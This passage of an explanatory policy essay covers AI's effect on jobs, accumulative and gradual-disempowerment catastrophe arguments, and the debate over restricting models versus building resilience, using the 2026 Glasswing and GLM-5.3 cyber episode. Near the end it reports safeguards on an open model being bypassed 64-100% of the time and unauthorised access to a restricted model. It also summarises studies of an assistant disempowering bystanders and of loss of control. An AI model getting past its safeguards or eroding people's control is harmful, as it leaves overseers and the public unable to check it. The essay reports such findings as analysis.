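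The evidence so far fits slow diffusion better than a rapid collapse of office work, but it does not establish that the transition will take decades. It also does not refute Amodei's five-year forecast, which runs until 2030, and the widening gap among young workers could be an early sign of displacement.

### Who says that AI did it?

Attributing a lost job to AI requires knowing what would have happened without AI. Researchers try to estimate this from less exposed occupations, but those differ in many other ways, including how much the pandemic and higher interest rates hurt them. Most exposure scores also measure what AI could do in a job, not what employers use it for.

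Asking employers is simpler, but they have reasons to misstate why they cut jobs. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) cites a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas in which companies blamed AI for 142,393 American job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026. That is 21% of all the cuts counted and 2.6 times the figure a year earlier. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is automating, while one that fears bad publicity may say "restructuring" instead. Companies also don't announce when they decide not to hire graduates, so the count leaves those decisions out.

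Better data would narrow the disagreement. A bipartisan pair of US senators has been pushing for more federal data on AI and work, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). Linking surveys of AI use to payroll records, as the Danish researchers did, would be more informative than another exposure score.

### What governments can do

| Tool | Position in December 2026 | Whom it tends to miss |
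|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI-related layoffs | Law in California; three US states have such rules | People never hired, and those dismissed in small numbers |
| Worker consultation | Long-standing EU law; mostly left to union contracts in the US | Workplaces without representatives |
| Limits on algorithmic management | California has passed a law; the EU has rules for platform work | People whom a human manager replaces with software |
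| Retraining | California has passed an AI training law for public colleges; a larger federal fund is only a bill | People with no suitable job to train for |
| Wage insurance | An older US scheme for workers hurt by trade has been closed to new groups since 2022 | People who find no new job |
| Taxes on AI companies | A federal bill | Everyone, unless the government spends the money on workers |

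California's governor signed the disclosure law, SB 951, on 30 September 2026. Employers there already had to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, relocations and closures, and they must now add information when AI or other automation wholly or substantially causes the job losses. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the size of layoff covered, the notice period and the penalties stay the same. Employers must judge whether AI was a substantial cause, much as employers in New York City judge whether their hiring software needs an audit. The law records dismissals, whereas the payroll evidence points mainly to reduced hiring, so even if it works perfectly it could miss most of the effect on young people.

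A companion law, SB 947, limits algorithmic management, the use of software to direct, assess and discipline staff. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies mainly on one must have a person corroborate the decision with other relevant information. The state's Chamber of Commerce opposed both laws, citing compliance costs and possible penalties. SB 947 does not stop employers from dismissing workers because software can now do their jobs.

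The EU passed a similar rule in 2024 for people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders, and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Under a 2002 directive, larger employers must also inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially. Consultation takes place before the change, when a team can still propose shorter hours or a slower introduction, but the directive does not give representatives a veto.

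Retraining is widely popular, but it helps only if it leads to a job. California's September package requires public colleges to train students and staff in AI, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). In The Straits Times, the Philippine economist JC Punongbayan sensibly proposes judging such schemes by whether trainees find work, keep it and earn more. He also recommends paid apprenticeships, because AI may take over the simple tasks beginners used to learn from.

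Wage insurance is for people who find a new job that pays less. The government covers part of the difference for a limited time:

Payment = share covered × (old wage − new wage)

If wage insurance covers half of lost pay, a call-centre worker who moves from a job paying $40,000 a year to one paying $32,000 receives $4,000 a year. This would help the many workers in Revelio's data who move to lower-paid office jobs, but not a graduate who has no previous wage.

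Taxes can fund support for workers, and they also affect whether employers choose people or software. An American employer pays payroll taxes of 7.65% on most wages, so a $50,000 employee costs $53,825 before other benefits. Software that does the same work for $52,000 is cheaper for the employer, although it costs more than the employee's wage. According to Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), his bill would make the companies that benefit most from AI pay into a federal trust fund for workers and communities. Such a charge could discourage uses of AI that make staff more productive as well as those that replace them, unless its drafters can distinguish between the two.

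A compute threshold triggers none of these tools. A company can replace clerks with a small, old model that falls under every threshold, while a hospital can use a frontier model to relieve a shortage of nurses without dismissing anyone. A government could ask developers to test how well new models do common jobs, which would give some warning of what employers might automate. It would still need another source of information on what employers were actually doing, because developers cannot provide that.

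Some support does not require proof that AI caused a job loss. A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October 2026 would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). This is a better trigger than an employer's statement about AI, because dismissed workers need to pay rent whether their jobs were automated or moved abroad. But graduates who settle for worse jobs do not raise the jobless rate, and those who find no job at all often have too little recent work to qualify for benefits.

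## Many small harms adding up to a large one

A wrongful benefit debt or a graduate's failure to find a first job does limited damage, and governments usually deal with such harms one at a time. Some researchers argue that enough of them together could cause a catastrophe as serious as any that a superintelligent AI might cause. The argument has two main versions. In one, small harms weaken society until it collapses. In the other, society keeps running, and may even grow richer, but people gradually lose their influence over it.

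### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Kasirzadeh, who developed the first version, counts a catastrophe as existential if it causes human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by an AI far more intelligent than people. In the best-known example, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, less severe disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

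Decisive and accumulative AI catastrophes both end in sudden collapse. A decisive event would destroy even a healthy society, but the trigger in an accumulative catastrophe causes collapse only because earlier damage has weakened society. Kasirzadeh compares this build-up of damage to that of greenhouse gases, where no single emission matters much.

Her analysis follows a disturbance through four stages:

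1. Something small goes wrong, such as a bug in one AI model.
2. The trouble reaches other systems that rely on that model.
3. It grows, because those systems build on the faulty output or feed it back to where it started.
4. Past some threshold, one more small push changes the whole arrangement abruptly.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. She calls it MISTER, after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, personalised propaganda has made sensible public debate almost impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into networks for attacking infrastructure, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

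Then an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids blacks out much of three continents. Already unstable financial markets crash, and protests turn into riots. People who no longer trust what they hear obstruct efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The blackouts that act as the trigger in this story are so large that they would be a disaster for a healthy society too. The scenario therefore depends on the earlier harms making the disaster permanent, and Kasirzadeh says little about how they would. She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere within weeks, but the world economy was already larger in 2021 than before the pandemic,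 which makes it poor evidence of permanent damage.

### When damage builds up

Small harms accumulate only if they arrive faster than society repairs them. A toy model with invented numbers makes the condition clearer. Let D be the damage to a society's institutions, on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (nothing works), and suppose that each year people repair this much of it:

Repair = 0.2 × D × (1 − D/100)

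More damage gives people more to repair, but it also leaves fewer working institutions to do the repairing.

| New damage each year | Level at which damage settles | Sudden extra damage that would cause collapse | Years to repair half of a small shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 89 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 11 | 77 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 28 | 45 | 7.4 |
| 6 | It never settles | None needed | It never recovers |

If new damage rises from 2 points a year to 4, the society survives, but a much smaller shock can now destroy it. Above 5 points a year, repair can never keep up. The accumulative hypothesis is therefore coherent, but it depends on the last factor in the formula. If people always repaired a fifth of the damage, however bad things were, even 6 points a year would settle at 30, and no single shock could start a runaway collapse. The most important question is whether AI damages a society's ability to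 repair itself.

*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, reports interviews with specialists who warned that optimisation tends to remove the diversity and spare capacity on which resilience depends. A specialist in food and water security explained that a farm relying on one technique has fewer ways to respond when that technique fails. These are informed opinions about a mechanism and do not measure how large its effect is.

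Societies have also slowly learned to defend themselves against spam and online scams. In the toy model, such learning would raise the 0.2. Some of the harms in MISTER may also offset one another. For example, people who have learned to distrust what they see online are harder to fool with a fake video, though also harder to warn about a real danger.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue more generally that each of the six steps from a first hazard to a permanent catastrophe needs its own argument. These steps include the failure of attempts to intervene and the failure of recovery. They give no probabilities, but separate arguments matter because the probabilities multiply. If each step has a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole chain has a 1.6% chance. At 80% a step, it has a 26% chance. The accumulative hypothesis is in effect that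 the later steps are likely, because each failure makes the next one harder to stop. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to test this with computer simulations.

### Gradual disempowerment

The second version of the argument does not require a collapse. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. One is that people influence them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They think a less visible reason may matter more: all three have always needed people to function.

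In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Shops stock coffee because customers have money, and most of them have it because they can do useful work. In culture, a belief that destroys the people who hold it tends to disappear with them, which limits how harmful beliefs can become. A state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Even a dictator must avoid angering the army too much, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd.

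The next premise is that AI will replace this participation, because it will do almost everything that people do, better or more cheaply. Competition pushes firms to replace people with AI, as in the forecasts of rapid job losses, and states face similar pressure from their rivals. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left the rest to people, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over the rest as well.

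The last premise is that the three systems are as likely to spread the problem as to contain it, so even a healthy state may fail to protect people from an economy that no longer needs them. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. Even if the state does protect people, it may leave them vulnerable in another way. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, its citizens depend on the state more than before, while the state depends on them less.

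In the milder outcome, *relative disempowerment*, people live comfortably but have little say in decisions anymore. In *absolute disempowerment*, they cannot get even basic necessities, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Either can happen without any AI seeking power or disobeying anyone.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) demonstrates a small version of this in simulated grid worlds, where an AI assistant helps one person while another shares the space. When the assistant could intervene directly and pursued what it inferred to be its user's goal, the bystander lost power to act in 96% of the worlds. When it instead tried to widen its user's options, this happened in 27%. A more capable assistant did not always do more harm. These worlds are far simpler than an economy, but the results show that serving one person loyally can harm another, and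 that the amount of harm depends on what designers ask the assistant to do.

| | Decisive catastrophe | Accumulative catastrophe | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent AI with the wrong goals | Many AI systems that each do limited damage | AI that outcompetes people in most roles |
| Course | Abrupt | Slow weakening, then sudden collapse | Slow loss of influence, perhaps without any crisis |
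| What people would notice beforehand | Possibly nothing | Institutions working worse | Possibly growing prosperity |

Kulveit and colleagues assume that capability grows steadily until AI can replace people almost everywhere, so their argument partly fits the scaling-based conception. A ceiling on capability would stop the process they describe. But the harm comes from what firms, voters and governments do with capable models, as the socio-technical conception holds. Kasirzadeh's argument depends less on capability, since fairly ordinary systems can spread distrust or help criminals.

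In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) concludes that because customers want AI that is good at many kinds of work, most remedies have to come after development and address how society uses the models and whether people can still meet their needs. Chin's historical parallel, the 2010 flash crash, is less helpful because that market soon recovered.

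### Influence without work

Retired people are an obvious counterexample to the claim that influence depends on work. They cannot strike and no longer earn wages, yet governments are usually afraid to cut their pensions. Their influence comes from voting and owning property. Norway is another counterexample. Its large oil income reduces its reliance on taxing wages, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

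Kulveit and colleagues rely on less fortunate cases, rentier states, where governments live off resources instead of taxes and tend to listen less to their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens receive generous public services but have little say in politics, which is closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment. The cases suggest that strong institutions can survive when the state does not depend on labour, and that weak ones may never develop. They do not show what would happen if the police and the courts no longer needed people either, because no country has tried it.

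Ownership could also protect people, since somebody has to own the machines, but it may protect their income better than their influence. Suppose people control 90% of the world's capital, which grows by 3% a year after they have paid their living expenses. AI systems control the other 10%, reinvest everything and grow it by 8% a year. After 50 years, people have more than four times their original capital but control only 46% of the total. Kulveit and colleagues give the historical example of English landowners, who lost power to industrialists despite starting with most of the wealth. Many of those landowners stayed rich, however, and few people today regret the change. Whether relative disempowerment is a catastrophe therefore depends partly on how much one values being in charge. Sienicki and Sienicki use "catastrophe" only for a permanent loss of influence, and point out that people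 who delegate decisions can often take them back.

*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a response on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, questions whether humans were ever in control and finds no convincing reason why AI systems would collude against them. It predicts that cheap copies of good models will keep ownership spread out and that American and Chinese systems will check each other. The point about collusion is a good objection to stories about an AI conspiracy, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require one, because competing firms can all replace their staff for the same reason without coordinating. The post is more persuasive on the effects of decentralisation, because people who own and direct their own AI systems would keep some of the influence they lose as workers.

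The evidence that the systems reinforce one another is also incomplete. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts in culture, because people's values shape how they vote and regulate, and that social media has already shifted elections. But in one of the best experiments, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones during the 2020 American election, and users' political attitudes barely changed over three months. That is too short a period to rule out a slow effect, but such an effect has not been established.

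### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both accounts predict a slow decline without explaining the social mechanism. In his reading, every feedback loop in these accounts makes matters worse, and the public watches passively. People have resisted in the past. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, though neither movement had much lasting effect on its own.

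Jedlička describes several mechanisms that could change the course of events. People act on what they believe about AI, true or not, just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. People who lose work may organise against AI, while those whose livelihoods depend on it may defend it. Some users will grow attached to AI companions, and others will rebel against systems that seem to limit their freedom. A single worldwide path is unlikely because the EU, China and the United States have such different institutions.

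He uses the term "social singularity" for the point when the expectation of superhuman AI alone causes an abrupt social change large enough to redirect the technology. For example, if enough voters believed machines were about to take most jobs, they might demand a ban that prevented the job losses.

The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative path as a zigzag to allow for temporary recoveries, and she names the limits of corrective feedback as an open problem. Kulveit and colleagues discuss attempts to resist and why these might fail, for example because AI-run security forces could prevent effective protest. But Jedlička is right that neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues say which groups would resist, when, or how likely they would be to succeed. California's new laws on layoffs and automated dismissal are a modest sign that voters and unions do react.

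Resistance might not make the future safer. In MISTER, riots speed up the collapse. Jedlička accepts that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it, and he offers no way to tell which mechanism would prevail. Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues appear to have replied in print.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) had already proposed a mechanism before the criticism appeared. Once AI systems allocate resources quickly, institutions come to see human deliberation as a wasteful delay and remove it. This explains the pressure inside institutions, but Jedlička's complaint is mainly about the people outside them.

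### What to measure early

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give three reasons why slow harm is easy to miss. No dramatic moment draws attention to it. Its causes are hard to separate, since loneliness may itself lead a person to use a chatbot more. Scoring a single answer is also easier than following a person for years. One of their examples is a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each sympathetic reply may be acceptable, but together they make reconciliation harder to imagine.

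They also warn that repetition does not prove harm, citing research in which people felt less lonely just after using an AI companion. A study therefore has to specify the bad outcome in advance and compare users with similar people who do not use the system.

| Area | Possible early sign | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers receive a smaller share of national income, and AI systems spend more money unsupervised | Trade or weaker unions can also reduce workers' share |
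| Culture | AI produces more of what people read and watch, and more people form close relationships with chatbots | People may prefer the results, or lack other company |
| State | People cannot follow new laws without AI, and courts and police rely on it more | Laws were growing more complex before AI |
| Recovery | Services take longer to return to normal after each shock | The later shocks may have been larger |

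The first three rows follow proposals by Kulveit and colleagues. The last row comes from the study of tipping points, which Kasirzadeh also draws on. The toy model shows the appeal of this last row, because recovery from a small shock takes twice as long when yearly damage rises from 1 point to 4, even though nothing has collapsed.

Some changes will be too slow for ordinary surveys to detect quickly. If trust in courts falls by one percentage point a year, two surveys of 1,000 people each cannot reliably detect the fall until they are more than four years apart. With 10,000 people in each, about a year and a half is enough. To track such changes, governments would need to start asking a consistent set of questions now, before they know which answers will matter.

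Individual conversations may give earlier warning. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for "situational disempowerment" in real chatbot use. This occurs when a conversation distorts someone's view of reality or leads them to judgements that are not really their own. Taking an AI's advice does not by itself count. The link to society as a whole is indirect. The same distortion could spread through the economy if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone but produce work that reflects human values less well.

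None of these indicators has an agreed danger level, and researchers have not settled what the indicators are supposed to show. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that even in the armed forces, gradual disempowerment needs a formal definition before anyone can track it over time.

### Policies about influence

As with job losses, people's share of decisions could keep shrinking even if every model passed its safety tests and every use was lawful, so somebody would have to track the combined effect.

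Kasirzadeh proposes a network of oversight bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, alongside central supervision of the most advanced AI. At present, a welfare ombudsman may see wrongful debts and a cyber agency may see attacks, but neither is responsible for checking whether the two together are weakening the same institutions. The network would need the power to act on its findings, because monitoring alone would not stop the decline.

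Kulveit and colleagues suggest human control of critical decisions, laws that people can understand without AI, and limits on what AI systems may own. They also suggest AI delegates that argue for a person's interests as fast as the systems they deal with. They regard the limits mostly as stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs, the harder firms will try to avoid it, and a country that adopts one alone may fall behind. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

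Taxing AI is the most developed proposal. *Token Taxes* recommends that governments pass a levy on AI use before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. But a government that depends on this tax comes to resemble the oil states the paper cites as a warning. Paying the money directly to citizens, as a right, would leave less of it under the government's control.

Alaska has similarly paid residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to save money, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. A secure right to income therefore depends on people's power to defend it, so a dividend would also require measures that keep elections and courts under human control.

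## Restricting models or strengthening society

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change work only slowly, want governments to counter dangerous uses of AI mainly through resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm, recover and adapt. Working courts and fair elections are part of that resilience. This approach treats an AI model as one of many things that a well-prepared society has to cope with. Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to keep the most dangerous models off the market, an approach that treats the model as the source of danger.

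### Four premises against restriction

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praised the pair's first essay, "AI as Normal Technology", and then asked what would follow if it were wrong. He agrees with them about jobs but not about danger. If AI is abnormal, he argues, governments may need "extraordinary regulations" to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan answered in May 2026 with a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their argument has four premises:

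1. Restriction depends on a single chokepoint, which is access to the most capable models.
2. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, reach the same capabilities within months.
3. A government that wants to keep a capability scarce must therefore impose harsher and harsher restrictions.
4. Resilience reduces harm whatever its source, including harm from models that nobody managed to restrict.

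They support the point about chokepoints by comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium. Enriched uranium is hard to make and hide, yet controlling it has taken inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but a finished model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it.

If restricting the best models delays everyone else by only a few months, a government that wants a longer delay needs broader restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan expect it to restrict open-weight models next, then paid access, then to require a licence for each release, and perhaps to limit where researchers may work. They recall that in the 1990s the US government tried to control encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Officials and courts eventually ended most of those controls, and encryption now protects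 online banking.

The last premise is the easiest to accept. A hospital that promptly installs security fixes is safer from attackers, whichever AI model they use and even if they use none. When computer worms spread across the early internet, companies built safer browsers, tested software automatically and paid outsiders to report flaws, and nobody restricted access to computers.

However, harsher restrictions follow only if the government wants to hold a capability back indefinitely. It could instead accept a delay of a few months, as recent proposals to pace development do. Kapoor and Narayanan partly concede this, saying that tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. There is some early evidence for the escalation they fear. According to Lambert's *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (2026), a US export restriction effectively banned Claude Fable 5 in June 2026,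 though this single episode does not establish a trend.

### What makes a measure "extraordinary"

Kapoor and Narayanan give three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It restricts an activity because of expected harm rather than demonstrated harm. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration. A measure need not have all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Here is one way to apply them:

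| Measure | Acts before demonstrated harm | Burdens those who did not cause it | Bypasses normal lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law requiring tests before a model's release | Yes | Yes, developers | No |
| A law requiring DNA makers to screen orders | Yes | Yes, DNA makers | No |
| Export controls on chips | Yes | Yes, chipmakers | Partly, because officials set the details |
| An emergency order against open-weight models | Yes | Yes, developers and users | Yes |

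Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening DNA orders (second row) as a form of resilience, but by their own criteria it is as extraordinary as a law on testing models. It also relies on a chokepoint, because relatively few companies make DNA to order. Screening is still a sensible policy, since it inconveniences few legitimate customers and stops an attack at a step that is hard to skip. But the example suggests that the criteria do not cleanly separate resilience from restriction. Much of the dispute is about where along the path to harm a government should intervene.

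Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that governments have neglected resilience. A president can restrict a few companies with a single order, whereas resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies. Both camps support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but Kapoor and Narayanan have seen no concrete federal action even on these. They conclude that governments must get better at ordinary policymaking. A critic could reply that resilience protects nobody if governments fail to build it, so the fair comparison is between the two approaches as governments would actually carry them out, flaws included.

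### Harm that arrives too fast

An engineered disease might leave no time to learn from small early losses. An outbreak that doubles every week grows about 16,000-fold in 14 weeks, and the first COVID-19 vaccines took roughly eleven months to develop and authorise. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make all of these harder to obtain now. This argument for preventing an attack is persuasive as long as those barriers hold, but it does little to show that society could absorb an attack that succeeds.

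Defence also takes time. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology. A hospital, for example, must find money, train staff and test new software before relying on it. The slow adoption that protects workers from sudden job losses therefore puts defenders at a disadvantage. If restricting models delays attackers by a few months, organisations can use that time to catch up.

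Older technologies may also be a poor guide. Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with fuzzers, programs that feed software strange inputs until it crashes. Fuzzers have long found flaws far faster than any person could, they are free, and defenders have benefited most from them. But someone with rare skills must still turn a crash into a working attack. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first AI model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. The comparison therefore applies much better to finding flaws than to exploiting them.

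The disagreement is widest over AI that improves AI. Thompson cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance of self-improving AI by 2028. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the first essay, predicts that within two to ten years self-improvement will produce models capable enough to overturn that essay's assumptions about what AI cannot do. If the leading company's research sped up that much, open-weight models might no longer catch up within months. Restriction would then work better than Kapoor and Narayanan expect, and matter more.

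Their first essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute makes some allowance for this. It divides resilience policies into four groups. Policies in three of them, such as protecting the free press, adding technical expertise to government and building early-warning systems, should help however AI develops. Those in the fourth, which include releasing open models and spreading authority among several regulators, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend this last group cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course.

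Thompson also worries about dangerous abilities that even developers do not foresee. This is a problem for both sides, because a government cannot screen orders for an ingredient nobody has thought of or write a test for an unknown ability. General defences such as spare hospital beds and practised emergency teams would still help.

### A head start of less than five months

Software security in 2026 tests these arguments in practice. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave only selected organisations access, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by early June.

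Unauthorised users from an online forum got into Mythos in April, almost immediately after access was restricted, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #165*. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that it built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells restricted models and competes with Z.ai, but a US government centre had already published its own assessment of the model's hacking abilities.

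Kapoor and Narayanan were therefore right that an open-weight model would follow within months. The value of the delay depends on what defenders did with that time.

### 217 fixes

Most of what Glasswing's partners did is invisible, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products quietly. Anthropic does publish a ledger of flaws in open-source software, which many products share and which volunteers often maintain. The security firm VulnCheck examined it in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). By 2 November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible flaws, of which 7,349 were in the ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the breakdown:

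| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not yet marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked the figures against Anthropic's dashboard and found that maintainers had published fixes for 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%, although the ledger marked only 217 as fixed. *Glasswing* also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its review with an advertisement.

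Both percentages make the maintainers look slower than they are. More than 60% of the ledger's entries had appeared since 8 September, so many maintainers had had less than two months to respond. Some reports also needed no fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had assessed or begun to assess 34 of them by early November. Of those 34, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor, and nine were still waiting for a decision.

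The backlog is nevertheless real. Maintainers fixed an average of about 90 flaws a month over Glasswing's first seven months (629 / 7). At that pace, fixing the other 4,458 would take more than four years, and Anthropic is still finding new ones. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it does not have enough people to check what its models find. It now sends unchecked reports to projects that ask for them, which leaves the checking to the maintainers.

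Supporters of restriction can argue that flaws were found much faster than they were fixed, even when most users of Mythos Preview were trusted defenders. If Anthropic had released the model to everybody in April, attackers could have searched the same software before anyone had fixed anything. Mozilla also fixed a large number of flaws in Firefox in one month, which suggests that well-staffed organisations can make good use of early access.

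But the open-source projects lacked people more than time, and a longer restriction would not have given them more people. That supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that governments should invest in defence, although Glasswing also gives little reason for optimism. A rich company gave a small set of projects free help and advance warning, which schools and small hospitals will usually not get, and most of the known flaws remained unfixed.

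The VulnCheck review also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. This could mean that the danger was exaggerated, that defenders fixed the important flaws first, or that attackers had not yet found them.

Evidence about attacks is just as hard to interpret. In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, saw no serious attack publicly linked to GLM-5.3. By the end of the month, after a run of critical flaws that some called "Black October", he was reconsidering in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He thought the strain on emergency security teams looked like "the system working". Outsiders cannot tell how many of those flaws were found using AI, or which model was used.

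### Shorter deadlines for defenders

A researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the maintainer privately and publishes it after a fixed period. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts that period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. The company explains that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so the company no longer expects flaws to stay secret for three months. Anthropic allows more time for flaws in critical infrastructure and offers possible fixes with its reports.

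A fix protects only the people who install it. Under the new policy, Anthropic will wait 30 days after a fix becomes available before it shares the full technical details. Flaws that attackers exploit typically take three months to patch, according to a finding by the rating agency Moody's reported in Infosecurity Magazine. Many organisations could therefore still be exposed when the details come out.

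When attackers and defenders have the same AI model, which side it favours depends partly on how quickly people can change the systems they use. A company that scans new software before selling it can remove flaws that no attacker has seen. Attackers have the advantage with old software that hospitals and water plants rarely update, because finding one flaw takes hours but replacing the equipment takes years.

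### One model, two countries

An invented example shows how much this matters. Criminals use the same downloaded model to attack 1,000 organisations a year in each of two countries. An attack can work only where an organisation has not installed the latest fixes. The days of service lost in a year are:

Days lost = attacks × share without fixes × chance of success × days to recover

| | Country A | Country B |
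|---|---|---|
| Organisations without the latest fixes | 10% | 60% |
| Days to recover from an attack | 2 | 15 |
| Days lost with an older model (50% chance of success) | 100 | 4,500 |
| Days lost with a newer model (75% chance of success) | 150 | 6,750 |

The older model does 45 times as much damage in country B as in country A, although a test of the model would give the same result in both. The newer model adds 50 lost days a year in A and 2,250 in B. In practice the difference would probably be greater, since criminals would notice where attacks are profitable.

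Delaying the newer model by five months would spare country B about 940 lost days in total. Halving its share of organisations without fixes, from 60% to 30%, would spare it 3,375 days every year that the newer model is in use. Resilience would help B more here, but if B needs five months to install the fixes, the delay is also worth having. The case for restriction would be much stronger if a single successful attack could kill a million people, because country A's defences would still let some attacks through.

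### Turning resilience into a policy

The goal of strengthening society is too vague to budget for. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework (Gandhi et al., 2025) makes it more specific by dividing a country's condition into three parts. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm worse, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is what a country can use straight away, including emergency teams and a habit of installing software fixes quickly. Adaptive capacity covers slower changes, such as training security staff or screening DNA orders. Officials choose measurable indicators for each part.

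Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia and found room for improvement in medical stockpiles, in the screening of orders for dangerous materials, and in how well government bodies follow security standards. But they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined what "enough" means. They found no cybersecurity index with useful detail, and many of their other sources only ranked countries against one another. They also left out loss of control over AI because researchers have not agreed on what a government should measure.

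That omission matters to Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), who argue in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that policymakers should see Mythos Preview as a warning about loss of control. Some defences work against both criminals and AIs acting without permission, since a well-protected network is harder for either to enter.

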